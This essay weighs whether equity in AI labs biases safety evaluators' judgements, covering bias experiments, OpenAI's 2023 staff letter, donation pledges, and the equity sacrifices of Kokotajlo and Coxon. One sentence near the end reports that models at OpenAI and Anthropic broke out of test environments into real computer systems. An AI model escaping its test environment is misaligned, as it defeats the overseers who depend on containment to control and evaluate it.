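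The auditors had no money at stake. They also had good reason to guard against bias, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after it was convicted of obstructing justice. When Moore and colleagues looked at the auditors' own valuations instead of their approvals, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance.

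The second experiment tested whether money makes the bias worse. Members of the public acted out the sale of a company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each. The advisers first reported to their clients. Then they privately gave the experimenters their own estimate of the company's value, and earned a $3 bonus if it was within $3 million of independent experts' valuation of $14 million. They had no reason to skew this private estimate, yet sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The buyers' advisers believed that their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

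Some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped for further work from the client. These differences in pay had no detectable effect on the advisers' private estimates. In the third experiment, everyone earned a flat fee, and whether advisers got to know their clients first had no detectable effect either, so simply being on one side apparently shifted the estimates.

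This supports the Anthropic employee who argued that surroundings distort people's views more than equity does. An evaluator with no shares still works for the lab and may want it to succeed, just as those advisers wanted a good price for a client they had just met. But the experiment's failure to detect an effect of pay is very little evidence about the effect of several million dollars. Advisers on performance pay stood to earn only a few extra dollars, at 50 cents for each $1 million that the price moved in their client's favour, and each of the six combinations of role and pay contained only about nine people.

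### From company accounts to AI models

An employee who uncovers accounting fraud generally knows that somebody has broken a rule and only has to decide whether to speak. Studies of whistleblowing therefore mostly measure deliberate silence, which is Tom's problem. Risk evaluators seldom have such a clear rule, and one who honestly explains away a strange result, as Priya did, sees nothing to report. The auditors' ambiguous cases are much closer to Priya's.

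Fraud also tends to hurt shareholders in the end, which may be why people with valuable options were so willing to report it in the experiment by Scheetz and colleagues. They suggest that some employees want to stop a fraud before it does lasting damage to the company. A model that harms outsiders might never lower the share price by much, so lab employees would have less of this motive to speak up.

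The sums also differ greatly. At the companies Oyer and Schaefer studied, a typical middle manager's grant was worth about a year's salary, while Anthropic's average employee held about $44 million in equity at its listing. Larger stakes should affect behaviour more, though perhaps not proportionally, and none of these studies covers ordinary employees with nearly that much to lose. The studies make it reasonable to expect that equity biases some safety judgements, but a lab can't use them to estimate how large the bias is.

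### The letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Staff were then waiting to sell shares in a tender offer led by Thrive Capital, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value in a sale earlier that year. The dismissal put the sale in doubt. By Monday more than 500 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, and the number soon passed 700. Within five days OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and the share sale later went ahead.

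An employee hoping to sell $1 million of profit units in the offer would have received only about a third of that at the earlier valuation, and possibly nothing if the company had fallen apart. At least some employees very likely thought about this over the weekend.

But almost every other motive also favored signing the letter. Many employees liked Altman and credited him with the company's success. The board gave them no details of what he had done wrong, and replaced its first interim chief executive within days. According to the letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission, which would alarm anyone who had spent years building it. Microsoft had offered all the employees jobs and promised to match their pay, so threatening to leave was not very risky. Once hundreds of colleagues had signed, anyone who hadn't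 was conspicuous. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said that staff had heard only two options, his return or the end of the company, and that some were afraid to oppose him.

The pending sale probably added some signatures, but we can't tell how many from the total, because nine in ten employees signed and they did so in view of one another. It would help to know whether people with large holdings signed more readily than recent hires with little to sell, but no such breakdown is public.

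The episode is also limited evidence about how equity affects employees' choices on safety. The board didn't cite a safety problem when it dismissed Altman, so employees were not choosing between their money and a specific warning. OpenAI's outside directors held no equity, which was meant to keep their judgement independent, but staff who held a lot of it used the letter to overturn the directors' decision in less than a week. Anthropic's financially disinterested trustees could one day face similar opposition from the company's staff.

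### A chief executive without shares

Altman had no direct stake in the sale. He had long said that he held no equity in OpenAI apart from a small indirect interest through an investment fund, and Fore reported in February 2026 that he still owned none. Yet under his leadership OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $852 billion in less than three years, and the company was at least as commercially aggressive as rivals whose founders own billions of dollars in stock.

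Altman's outside investments include Stripe, Reddit and the nuclear fusion firm Helion, according to Fore, and Reddit licenses its content to OpenAI. Still, these investments give him far less reason to expand OpenAI than a normal founder's shareholding would. Power, fame, rivalry and a sincere belief in the technology could each be enough to make someone build quickly. We can't tell from one case how Altman would have behaved with a large shareholding, but it is a good reason to doubt that taking away someone's shares will make them cautious.

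### Well-paid dissenters

In 2026 some of the best-paid researchers in the AI industry publicly opposed their own employers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, an auditing bill in California. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. At Anthropic, several employees publicly endorsed the concerns of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed a petition called "pacing the frontier".

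All this shows that equity does not reliably silence people, but the petition's 1,000 signatories are a small part of the workforce. OpenAI and Anthropic together have more than 9,000 employees, so even if nobody at Google had signed, only around one in nine of them would have. By contrast, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter, which protected the value of their holdings. That gap is in the direction Scholl's argument implies, but the two documents differ in too many ways for it to measure the effect of money, since the 2023 letter was a response to an emergency at a single company.

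Signing a petition is also much easier than holding up a release. The petition concerns the whole industry, so it puts little pressure on any one lab, and one signature among a thousand barely raises the chance that the signer's own shares will fall. An evaluator could sincerely support a slower pace for everyone and still give their own company's model the benefit of the doubt.

Opposing an employer can carry other risks, including dismissal. News broke on October 1, 2026 that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff for what it called mishandling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, an outside research group that OpenAI had asked to audit a security incident. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over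 how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR. In a joint letter, the three wrote that talk of their dismissal was making remaining employees "afraid to speak".

The researchers who spoke out most freely may have been able to because of their pay. Curi notes that packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and a severe shortage of people with the right skills, gave elite researchers enormous leverage over their employers. Some also had favourable vesting schedules, and an employee who has already sold several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to lose their job.

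## What good can an employee do by accepting the equity?

Joe Carlsmith believes the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future. He still accepted equity when he joined Anthropic in November 2025. Adam Scholl publicly asked him why he was comfortable with that, since his work on Claude's character could lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe to train further or release.

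Carlsmith replied that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He valued it partly for what he could donate. He thought many people with broadly altruistic aims should be glad that various Anthropic employees, including some leaders and safety staff, hadn't refused their equity, though this would depend on how much they gave away and to whom. He also wanted the money for his own security, the freedom to change careers or fund his own projects, and the means to help his family and perhaps raise children.

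He set aside the question of what labs should require of all their staff, and described his own decision as provisional. He might give up the equity if his role, the situation in AI, or his view of the downsides changed, but he doesn't appear to have announced a different decision since then. He acknowledged that he has a conflict of interest, because the equity he expects to receive already gives him a stake in the company's success.

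### Money and independence

An employee with enough savings can afford to resign, or to lose their job for raising an alarm. Someone who spends $100,000 a year could live indefinitely on about $2.5 million, if it earned 4 percent a year after tax and inflation. Selling equity in a single tender offer could raise that much, which would take about ten years to save from salary at $200,000 a year.

Equity provides this independence only once the employee has sold it. Unvested equity is a reason to stay, and an employee who takes on a large mortgage expecting to sell stock becomes less free. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending and financial commitments low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall, though he recognised that the equity might still distort his incentives.

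The first few million dollars make an employee independent, and the rest mostly lets them live more lavishly or give more away. The average employee's holding at Anthropic's listing was about $44 million, more than 17 times the $2.5 million in this example. The altruistic case for accepting a very large grant therefore depends mainly on donations.

Equity might also help an employee persuade colleagues. Someone in the discussion with Carlsmith suggested that a call for caution is more persuasive inside a lab when the speaker's own shares would fall along with everyone else's. This is plausible, but the same person doubted that it would work on the public, who can't easily tell what benefits the company and often assume that warnings about extinction are advertising.

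### Anthropic's donation match

Anthropic adds its own shares to those that employees pledge to charity. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists a donation-matching plan among the contracts filed with the company's prospectus. According to Canelakes, the plan gives three shares for each share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each share that newer employees pledge.

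The match covers only part of each person's equity. Anthropic's job listings in 2022 offered the 3-to-1 match on up to half of a grant. By late 2025, its careers page offered a 1-to-1 match on up to a quarter (Field, 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*). Staff who pledged under the earlier terms have apparently kept them.

For a grant worth $1 million, the largest matched gift would work out as follows, ignoring tax and later changes in the share price.

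| | Early employee | Later employee | Employee who refuses the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges | $500,000 | $250,000 | nothing |
| Anthropic adds | $1,500,000 | $250,000 | nothing |
| Charity receives | $2,000,000 | $500,000 | nothing |
| Employee keeps | $500,000 | $750,000 | nothing |

A colleague who refused the grant would have to donate $400,000 a year from their salary for five years to match the early employee's $2 million. Donating shares also usually avoids the tax an employee would owe on selling them.

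Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost of the match, as they do with stock pay. Weinberg's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reports that this cost appeared in figures shown to prospective investors, and that the company recorded it as a non-cash expense. A donor who thinks charities would use the money better than Anthropic's other investors has one more reason to accept the equity.

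### How much might reach charity?

TechCrunch, a technology news site, estimated on the day of Anthropic's listing that the company's charitable commitments were worth about $156 billion. According to Canelakes, the estimate covers employee pledges, the match and the company's own charitable fund, at a share price of about $95. It excludes the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would have been worth roughly $128 billion at the same price.

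| Source of the money | Value at $95 a share | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pledges | $23 billion | When the money will reach working charities |
| Anthropic's match | $53 billion | The same |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $80 billion | No timetable for spending it |
| Founders' pledge | $128 billion | The founders can change their minds |

Only the first two rows depend on ordinary employees accepting equity. Together they total $76 billion, and would be worth about $97 billion at the December 3 price of $121. There are about 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, which implies that roughly two thirds of the pledged stock qualifies for the higher match.

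About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the programme. Their pledges would have been worth about $20 billion at the listing price, less than a tenth of the roughly $235 billion that employees then held in options and other awards. Employees may give away much more later, but the donations so far justify accepting equity only for those who make them.

The Public Benefit Fund would exist whether or not a particular employee took their shares. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes it as a wholly owned company that could make large gifts to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose out to AI. The fund can't spend its Anthropic shares on lobbying or political donations. It started with 5 percent of Anthropic, and the board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half above a set baseline.

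The founders' pledge is much less certain. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the prospectus describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, and doesn't specify when the founders will give or to whom. The founders could give away most of their shares and still keep control, because a special share gives them 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters. A founder who gave away 98 percent of their own stock could still help decide how to cast those votes.

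Even irrevocable gifts may take years to do any good. Many donors use a donor-advised fund, a charitable account where gifts are final but the donor can advise later on where the money goes. These accounts have no annual payout requirement. Many employees also can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. In AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Adam Nash expects this generation to give faster. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest because he runs a company that provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic staff.

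Delay matters especially to donors who think AI could soon cause a catastrophe, because money that reaches a safety group in 2035 can't help prevent one in 2029.

If an employee refuses equity they would have donated, charity could still receive some of its value through other shareholders. Employee pledges, the match, the Public Benefit Fund and the founders' pledge together cover about a sixth of Anthropic's stock. If the refusal led the company to issue $1 million less in shares, the holdings intended for charity would gain about $170,000 in value. But Anthropic might use the shares to recruit someone else.

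### Donating shares at OpenAI

Employees of a private lab can't always donate their equity when they want to. Field reports that OpenAI let staff donate in 2021 and 2022 and then stopped for about three years. In 2024, after employees sold about $1.5 billion of shares to SoftBank in a tender offer, OpenAI told staff to expect a chance to donate soon, but then put the plan on hold indefinitely. Employees complained at company meetings, partly because OpenAI had used the prospect of donating to attract recruits.

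In November 2025, shortly after its restructuring, the company announced a new donation round for current and former employees. It gave them less time to decide than the 20 business days that US rules require for a tender offer, though it strongly recommended they consult a tax or financial adviser. Field's source said some people had fewer units left to donate because of the earlier hold and the lack of notice.

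An OpenAI employee who accepted equity in 2022 and planned to donate it soon would have had to wait about three years. They could have sold shares in a tender offer and donated the cash, but they would generally have owed tax on the gain. OpenAI decided when they could give, so they had a reason to stay on good terms with the company while they waited.

### Does giving the shares away remove the conflict?

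A pledge reduces what an employee personally stands to lose. Suppose Tom, the calculating evaluator with $4 million in shares, joined Anthropic early and pledges half of them. A 5 percent fall in the price would cost him $100,000 instead of $200,000. But his charities would be owed $2 million of his shares and $6 million of the company's, so the same fall would cost them $400,000.

Whether Tom now has more reason to protect the share price depends on how much he cares about those charities. Let w be the value he puts on a dollar for charity, compared with a dollar of his own. If S is the value of his shares before the pledge, his stake afterwards is

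0.5 × S + w × 2 × S

This is less than S only if w is below 0.25. If Tom values a charity's dollar half as much as his own, the pledge raises his stake from $4 million to the equivalent of $6 million. For a newer employee who pledges a quarter and gets the 1-to-1 match, the break-even value of w is 0.5. The match therefore gives the share price the most influence over people who care a lot about their causes.

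The Anthropic employee who said that shares barely affected their decisions concedes that pledged money is still a source of bias. But they argue that anyone willing to give half their wealth to strangers should care far more about what Anthropic's models do to the world than about that money. This is a good reply for deliberate choices, since an altruist who sees the risks clearly would not endanger a million people to protect a $400,000 donation.

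The reply works less well when the risk is unclear. Suppose a charity can save a life for $5,000, so losing $400,000 in donations means 80 fewer lives saved. If the release has a one in a thousand chance of killing a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths, and a delay is clearly better. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death, and the donations seem to matter more. The altruist's decision therefore depends on an estimate of risk, and owning shares could bias that estimate.

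Charity could even make the bias harder to notice. Priya, the sincere evaluator, might guard against wanting a bigger house but not against wanting to pay for more malaria nets. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people's private estimates shifted in their client's favour even when they had nothing to gain from it. An evaluator whose favourite charities own Anthropic stock has one more reason to favour Anthropic.

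Across the whole company, the pledges, the match, the Public Benefit Fund and the founders' promised shares were worth about $248 billion at the listing price. A 5 percent fall in the share price would remove $12.4 billion, enough to save nearly 2.5 million people at $5,000 a life. No charity could save lives at that rate with so much money, and much of it will go to other causes. Still, a sincere person could use this arithmetic to defend almost any release.

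The Public Benefit Fund adds a further incentive. TechCrunch reported that the fund's baseline is the listing price of $83, according to Canelakes, so the board could first enlarge the fund at about $124.50 a share. At that price Anthropic would be worth around $2.25 trillion, and another 2 percent of the company would be worth $45 billion. On December 3 the share price was less than 3 percent below $124.50, so an employee who wanted the fund to grow for the public's benefit would have had a reason to dislike bad news that week.

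All these effects end once the charities sell their shares and hold something unrelated to AI. So for a donor who wants to remove the conflict, the date of the sale matters as well as the size of the gift. Some early Anthropic employees appear to have kept more of their wealth in the company. According to a colleague who helps others plan their donations, many used cash from earlier share sales to exercise more options, because the tax rules could greatly increase what they could later give if the price rose. That may well have been the best way to raise money for charity.

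One Anthropic employee keeps a written list of things that would make them quit, and has resolved not to count their pay or their pledged donations as a reason to stay or to keep quiet. This rule is sensible, but it can't correct a bias the employee hasn't noticed.

Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have gone further than a partial pledge. AsiaOne reports that in 2025 they moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit to avoid profiting from it personally. The nonprofit will still have more to spend if Anthropic does well. The couple also founded Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked before joining Anthropic.

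### When colleagues fund the same causes

A gift of $2 million is less than 0.003 percent of the $76 billion that Anthropic employees and the company's match may give to charity. If colleagues support the same charities, one more gift may pay only for projects that those charities had considered too weak to fund.

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes an argument from Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, that if a lot of money will reach the charities you support next year, your own dollars are worth more now. In an example from the discussion, a $100,000 gift would increase funding by 9 percent in the current year but by only 1 percent the next. An employee who must wait years to vest and sell may be giving when the money helps least.

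This argument is much stronger for some causes than for others. AI safety research is a small field that could run short of good projects or people to do them. Efforts to reduce extreme poverty could absorb far more money, and the philosopher Peter Singer tells AsiaOne that the new AI fortunes are a "once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to reduce it. An employee who wants to give cash to very poor people has little reason to worry that colleagues' donations will already have met the need.

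The match may also steer money away from the safety work that needs it most. It covers only gifts to US 501(c)(3) charities, which can do limited lobbying and can't support candidates. Some donors think that groups campaigning for new laws are shorter of money than safety research, which they believe already has plenty. The Anthropic employee who said that shares barely affected their decisions pledged half their equity to such charities, but now thinks this may have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good even without the match and the tax advantages. Employees can still sell their unpledged shares, once they are allowed to, and donate the proceeds to political causes.

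Abundant donations from colleagues strengthen the case for a risk evaluator to refuse equity. Thousands of people at Anthropic can give away Anthropic stock, but very few can assess its models without owning any. Colleagues' donations may partly replace those of an evaluator who refuses, but if the evaluator accepts, the lab may have no one else who can judge its models without that stake.

### Safety groups that depend on lab stock

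Some of the money will probably go to organisations that test AI models, study their risks or propose rules for AI companies. Suppose such a group expects its donors to give it $20 million in Anthropic shares. If it recommends a halt to training and the share price falls by 20 percent, the gift shrinks by $4 million. The group would have much the same conflict of interest as an evaluator inside the company.

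A group that sold donated shares as soon as they arrived would be protected from changes in the price, but it would still need to please its donors. One critic compares this arrangement to drug companies paying for the institutes that evaluate their drugs. Even if no donor asks for a favourable report, employees who believe in Anthropic's approach will naturally prefer groups whose work fits with it, and those groups will grow faster than groups that want to stop the company. Another critic expects the money to pay for a lot of technical research and almost no campaigning to prohibit more powerful AI.

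The first critic said that if the worry is right, within five years Anthropic stock should provide more than 40 percent of the funding for nonprofit AI safety work, and groups that have called for binding limits on AI development should have grown more slowly than the rest. By the critic's test, the worry is wrong if other sources still provide more than half the money and the groups' findings lead to binding limits on Anthropic.

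It is too early to judge these predictions, and several things could keep them from coming true. Governments and foundations with no ties to the labs also fund AI safety, and Anthropic's staff don't all agree with their employer. Many employees of the big labs signed the petition to slow AI development, and they might well donate to groups with the same aim. According to Canelakes, Anthropic itself has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. So the company will pay for political work as well as research, though it presumably chose a group whose aims it shares.

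The donors could also reduce the problem by leaving groups that evaluate Anthropic to other funders. A gift to a malaria charity doesn't compromise anyone's judgement of Claude. But the worry is serious for employees who accepted equity so they could fund independent scrutiny of AI companies, because their money may make that scrutiny less independent.

Donated shares give charities little power over Anthropic. The company makes its matching gifts in Class N stock, which generally has no votes. Rijo reports that two charitable shareholders have irrevocably given their votes to Dario Amodei.

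### Investing in AI to pay for safety

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety work, faced a similar choice as an investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which Moskovitz also joined. Tallinn describes his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety, and he gives three reasons. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would probably have found other investors without him. Second, he can give more when he is richer. Third, the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly, which is also when AI shares should be worth the most.

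Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, declined a chance to invest in Anthropic. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased the risk of human extinction. He also wanted to avoid becoming biased towards the company in what he thought and said.

Tallinn accepts that the signal was a real drawback and says it made him hesitate. He also thinks it fair to ask what would happen if everyone in his position followed the same policy. If all the investors who worried about AI had refused to invest, Anthropic might have found it harder to start. Tallinn doubts this, but he allows that having investors who shared its concerns may have helped the company recruit at first. He also concedes that his plan works badly if the danger comes very soon, because shares in private companies are hard to sell.

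Some of this reasoning applies to employees. A lab probably won't slow down because one person refuses their shares, just as Anthropic would probably have found another investor without Tallinn. Dai's concern about signalling approval applies less to employees, because working at Anthropic already signals some approval. His concern about bias applies more to evaluators, because their job is to judge the company's models, while Tallinn only had to decide whether to buy its stock.

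Tallinn's point about fast progress doesn't depend on owning shares in one's own employer, either. An evaluator with cash could buy shares in chipmakers, which should also do well if AI advances quickly. Carlsmith already owned various AI-related stocks when he joined Anthropic. Scholl would prefer that evaluators avoid such stocks too, but considers them a much smaller problem, because lab employees usually have far more influence over their own company's value than over other companies' value.

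## What happened when employees gave up equity, and were they believed?

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher whose work included forecasting AI progress. In 2023 he told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". According to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, Altman said he agreed, but Kokotajlo saw little change. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him vested equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth.

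### OpenAI's exit papers

The threat to his equity came from a line in OpenAI's paperwork for new employees, which required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release is usually just a promise not to sue over past events, so even a recruit who read the line closely might have thought it harmless.

The release that leavers actually received was much broader. It banned them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox report of May 17, 2024 that Willison quotes. It also covered opinions based on public information. In an example from the reporter, Kelsey Piper, which Whistleblowers Blog repeats, a former employee might break the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest public research paper was poor.

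OpenAI also gave people little time to think. In a second article for Vox, on May 22, Piper described two cases in which the papers expired after seven days. OpenAI told one employee who asked for two more weeks that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". Most departing employees signed. When one found a lawyer and kept refusing, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and threatened instead to exclude him from future tender offers. He would have kept the units but had no practical way to sell them while OpenAI remained private. The incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity also let OpenAI, at its sole discretion, cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed.

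Kokotajlo's refusal became known partly through an online forum, where the user simeon_c suggested that AI safety funders should reward him. Kokotajlo replied that he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined, but had taken on no new obligations when he left. He also gave the 85 percent estimate. Vox's first article mentioned his decision.

Altman apologised the day after that article appeared. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Piper's second article cast doubt on his claim not to have known, because Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023. Chief executives don't read everything they sign, but these papers gave the company sweeping power over its employees' pay. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and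 that the team had noticed it only about a month earlier. Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee to sign the release or lose their units.

On May 23, OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed (NBC Los Angeles, 2024). OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the company had made the same promise in return. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the people released as "a majority" of past employees.

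The statement covered people who had refused to sign, so Kokotajlo apparently kept his vested units. It didn't fully settle whether he could sell them. Piper urged OpenAI to promise that it would never exclude anyone from a tender offer for criticising the company or declining to sign something. OpenAI said only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change. If Kokotajlo still had all his units in August 2026, they had probably risen to several times their 2024 value, since OpenAI's valuation had grown about tenfold. (Each unit gained less than that, because the company had issued a lot of new stock.)

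### How much Kokotajlo expected to lose

Kokotajlo told the New York Times that his equity was worth roughly $1.7 million, while TIME put it at about $2 million. If it made up 85 percent of his family's wealth, as estimated, losing it would have left them with about $300,000 by the first figure or $350,000 by the second. The units had no market price, and Kokotajlo said it was unclear how to value them.

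Kokotajlo said the 85 percent was a share of his family's wealth before he gave up the equity. A forum user had asked whether the family had $15 or $100 left for every $85 he gave up, and he answered $15. If the answer had been $100, he would have given up 46 percent of the family's wealth.

He wrote at the time that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future but wasn't sure what he would want to say. In an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he and his wife had talked it over, consulted friends and taken legal advice. They nearly signed, reasoning that OpenAI would never dare to sue him or cancel his equity, so he could criticise the company anyway. He imagined that many others had accepted this argument. Some of his friends had simply signed on their last day without reading the whole document.

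Patel suggested that the threat looks like an obvious bluff in hindsight, but Kokotajlo hadn't seen it that way. He expected a small news story, some praise from people who worry about AI, and a real loss. He was also afraid of accidentally breaking the law. The loss he expected is the right measure of his commitment, because he couldn't have known that journalists and OpenAI's own staff would take his side.

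### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, mostly at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and wrote in seven posts on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

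In an interview the next day for Axios' *Scoop*, Coxon said that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that no equity there vests before six months. He added, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". By that account, his first shares would have vested in early November, shortly before the company's listing. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that Coxon joined only in July, in which case he was even further from vesting.

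Coxon still held equity in OpenAI, so his statement about having nothing to gain applied only to Anthropic. But it's hard to see his warning as an attempt to help OpenAI at a rival's expense. He was harsher about OpenAI, saying its staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He also said the solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, which would probably lower the value of his OpenAI equity.

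Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. By September 13, according to paddo, the first post had 169 million views, compared with about 6 million for Jan Leike's 2024 announcement that he was leaving OpenAI over safety. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development, though paddo notes that he was already drafting it.

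Some of Coxon's colleagues endorsed what he had written:

- Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, wrote "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan clearly on track to align a superintelligence.
- Samuel Marks, who leads the company's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also quotes him on why companies keep building anyway, which he put down to commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.
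- Joe Benton, another Anthropic researcher, joined Marks in calling Coxon's account "broadly accurate", according to paddo.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the time called for "extreme caution", which falls short of an endorsement. On September 13, Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He accepted much of Coxon's description of the danger, but not the remedy. The day before, he had published an essay arguing for a slower pace that "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

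Sceptics raised the old charge that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon had already written that this was "not a marketing stunt". Others pointed to his short time at Anthropic, or to signs of a planned launch. The Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before his posts appeared, and three accounts that focus on AI policy shared the posts within 15 minutes. paddo points out that people who leave with a message normally arrange coverage in advance, and that doing so has no bearing on whether the message is true.

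His lost equity can't explain much of the initial attention, because the posts had drawn more than 100 million views before Axios reported the loss. Paddo credits the colleagues who confirmed his account. Their support probably helped a great deal, but so did the timing. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that their models had broken out of test environments into real computer systems, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

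### Three ways to give up equity

Giving up equity can mean declining a grant, leaving before it vests or forfeiting vested equity. These acts have different costs and reveal different things about a person.

| What the person does | What it costs | What it suggests about them |
|---|---|---|
| Declines a grant and keeps working | The whole grant, but not the job or salary | They want to do the work without the conflict of interest |
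| Leaves before equity vests | The unvested equity, as for anyone who resigns | They would rather leave now than wait for the money |
| Forfeits vested equity | Pay they have already earned | They value something, such as the freedom to speak, more than that money |

Coxon left before his equity vested, but it's easy to overstate how much this cost him. Suppose he had a $4 million grant (an invented figure) that vested evenly over four years after a six-month cliff. By leaving at month four, he would have lost all $4 million, but by leaving at month six he would still have lost $3.5 million. So not waiting the extra two months would have cost him $500,000, plus any later rise in the value of that equity. That's still a lot of money to turn down for two months' work, which suggests that he meant what he said. But many people leave jobs before their equity vests because they dislike the work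 or have a better offer, so we can't infer much about why he left from the loss alone.

Kokotajlo's choice is easier to interpret, because he had already resigned and could have kept all his equity by signing a non-disparagement agreement. All he gained by refusing was the freedom to criticise OpenAI.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another OpenAI researcher, made a similar choice shortly before Kokotajlo. By Kokotajlo's account, Aschenbrenner had been there for less than a year and had no vested equity, so the company offered to let some vest if he signed the exit papers. He refused, and Kokotajlo believes he never got the equity. If so, Aschenbrenner lost the money and Kokotajlo did not, though Aschenbrenner's sacrifice received less attention. OpenAI could more easily defend its conduct towards Aschenbrenner, since it was offering him something extra rather than threatening to take away pay he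 had earned.

All three men accepted equity when they joined and gave it up, or expected to, only as they left, so their experience is a poor guide for an employee who wants to refuse a grant and stay. That employee would probably get no press coverage and would have to keep working beside people who had accepted equity.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Giving up a fortune is good evidence that a person is sincere, because few people would do it for a story they don't believe. Kokotajlo told Patel that the loss seemed smaller to him because he expected superintelligence to transform the world by the end of the decade, after which extra money might not matter much. His sacrifice is still evidence that he believed this forecast, because the forecast would make the loss seem smaller only to someone who believed it.

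It's much weaker evidence that the forecast was right. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a lab's next model is dangerous. Out of every 1,000 employees, two would sincerely raise an alarm if the model were dangerous, and one would do so by mistake if it were safe. One more would raise an alarm either way, to get attention. A warning that costs nothing should then raise the listener's estimate to

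(0.1 × 3) / (0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2) ≈ 14%

If the warning comes with a sacrifice that the attention-seeker would never make, the estimate becomes

(0.1 × 2) / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 18%

An even larger sacrifice wouldn't make the listener more confident that the employee is right, because the listener is already sure that the employee is sincere. The listener needs evidence about the model itself, or about how often people like this employee turn out to be right.

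Kokotajlo estimated a 70 percent chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine learning researcher estimated a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly severe. We can't judge which estimate is better by who gave up more money.

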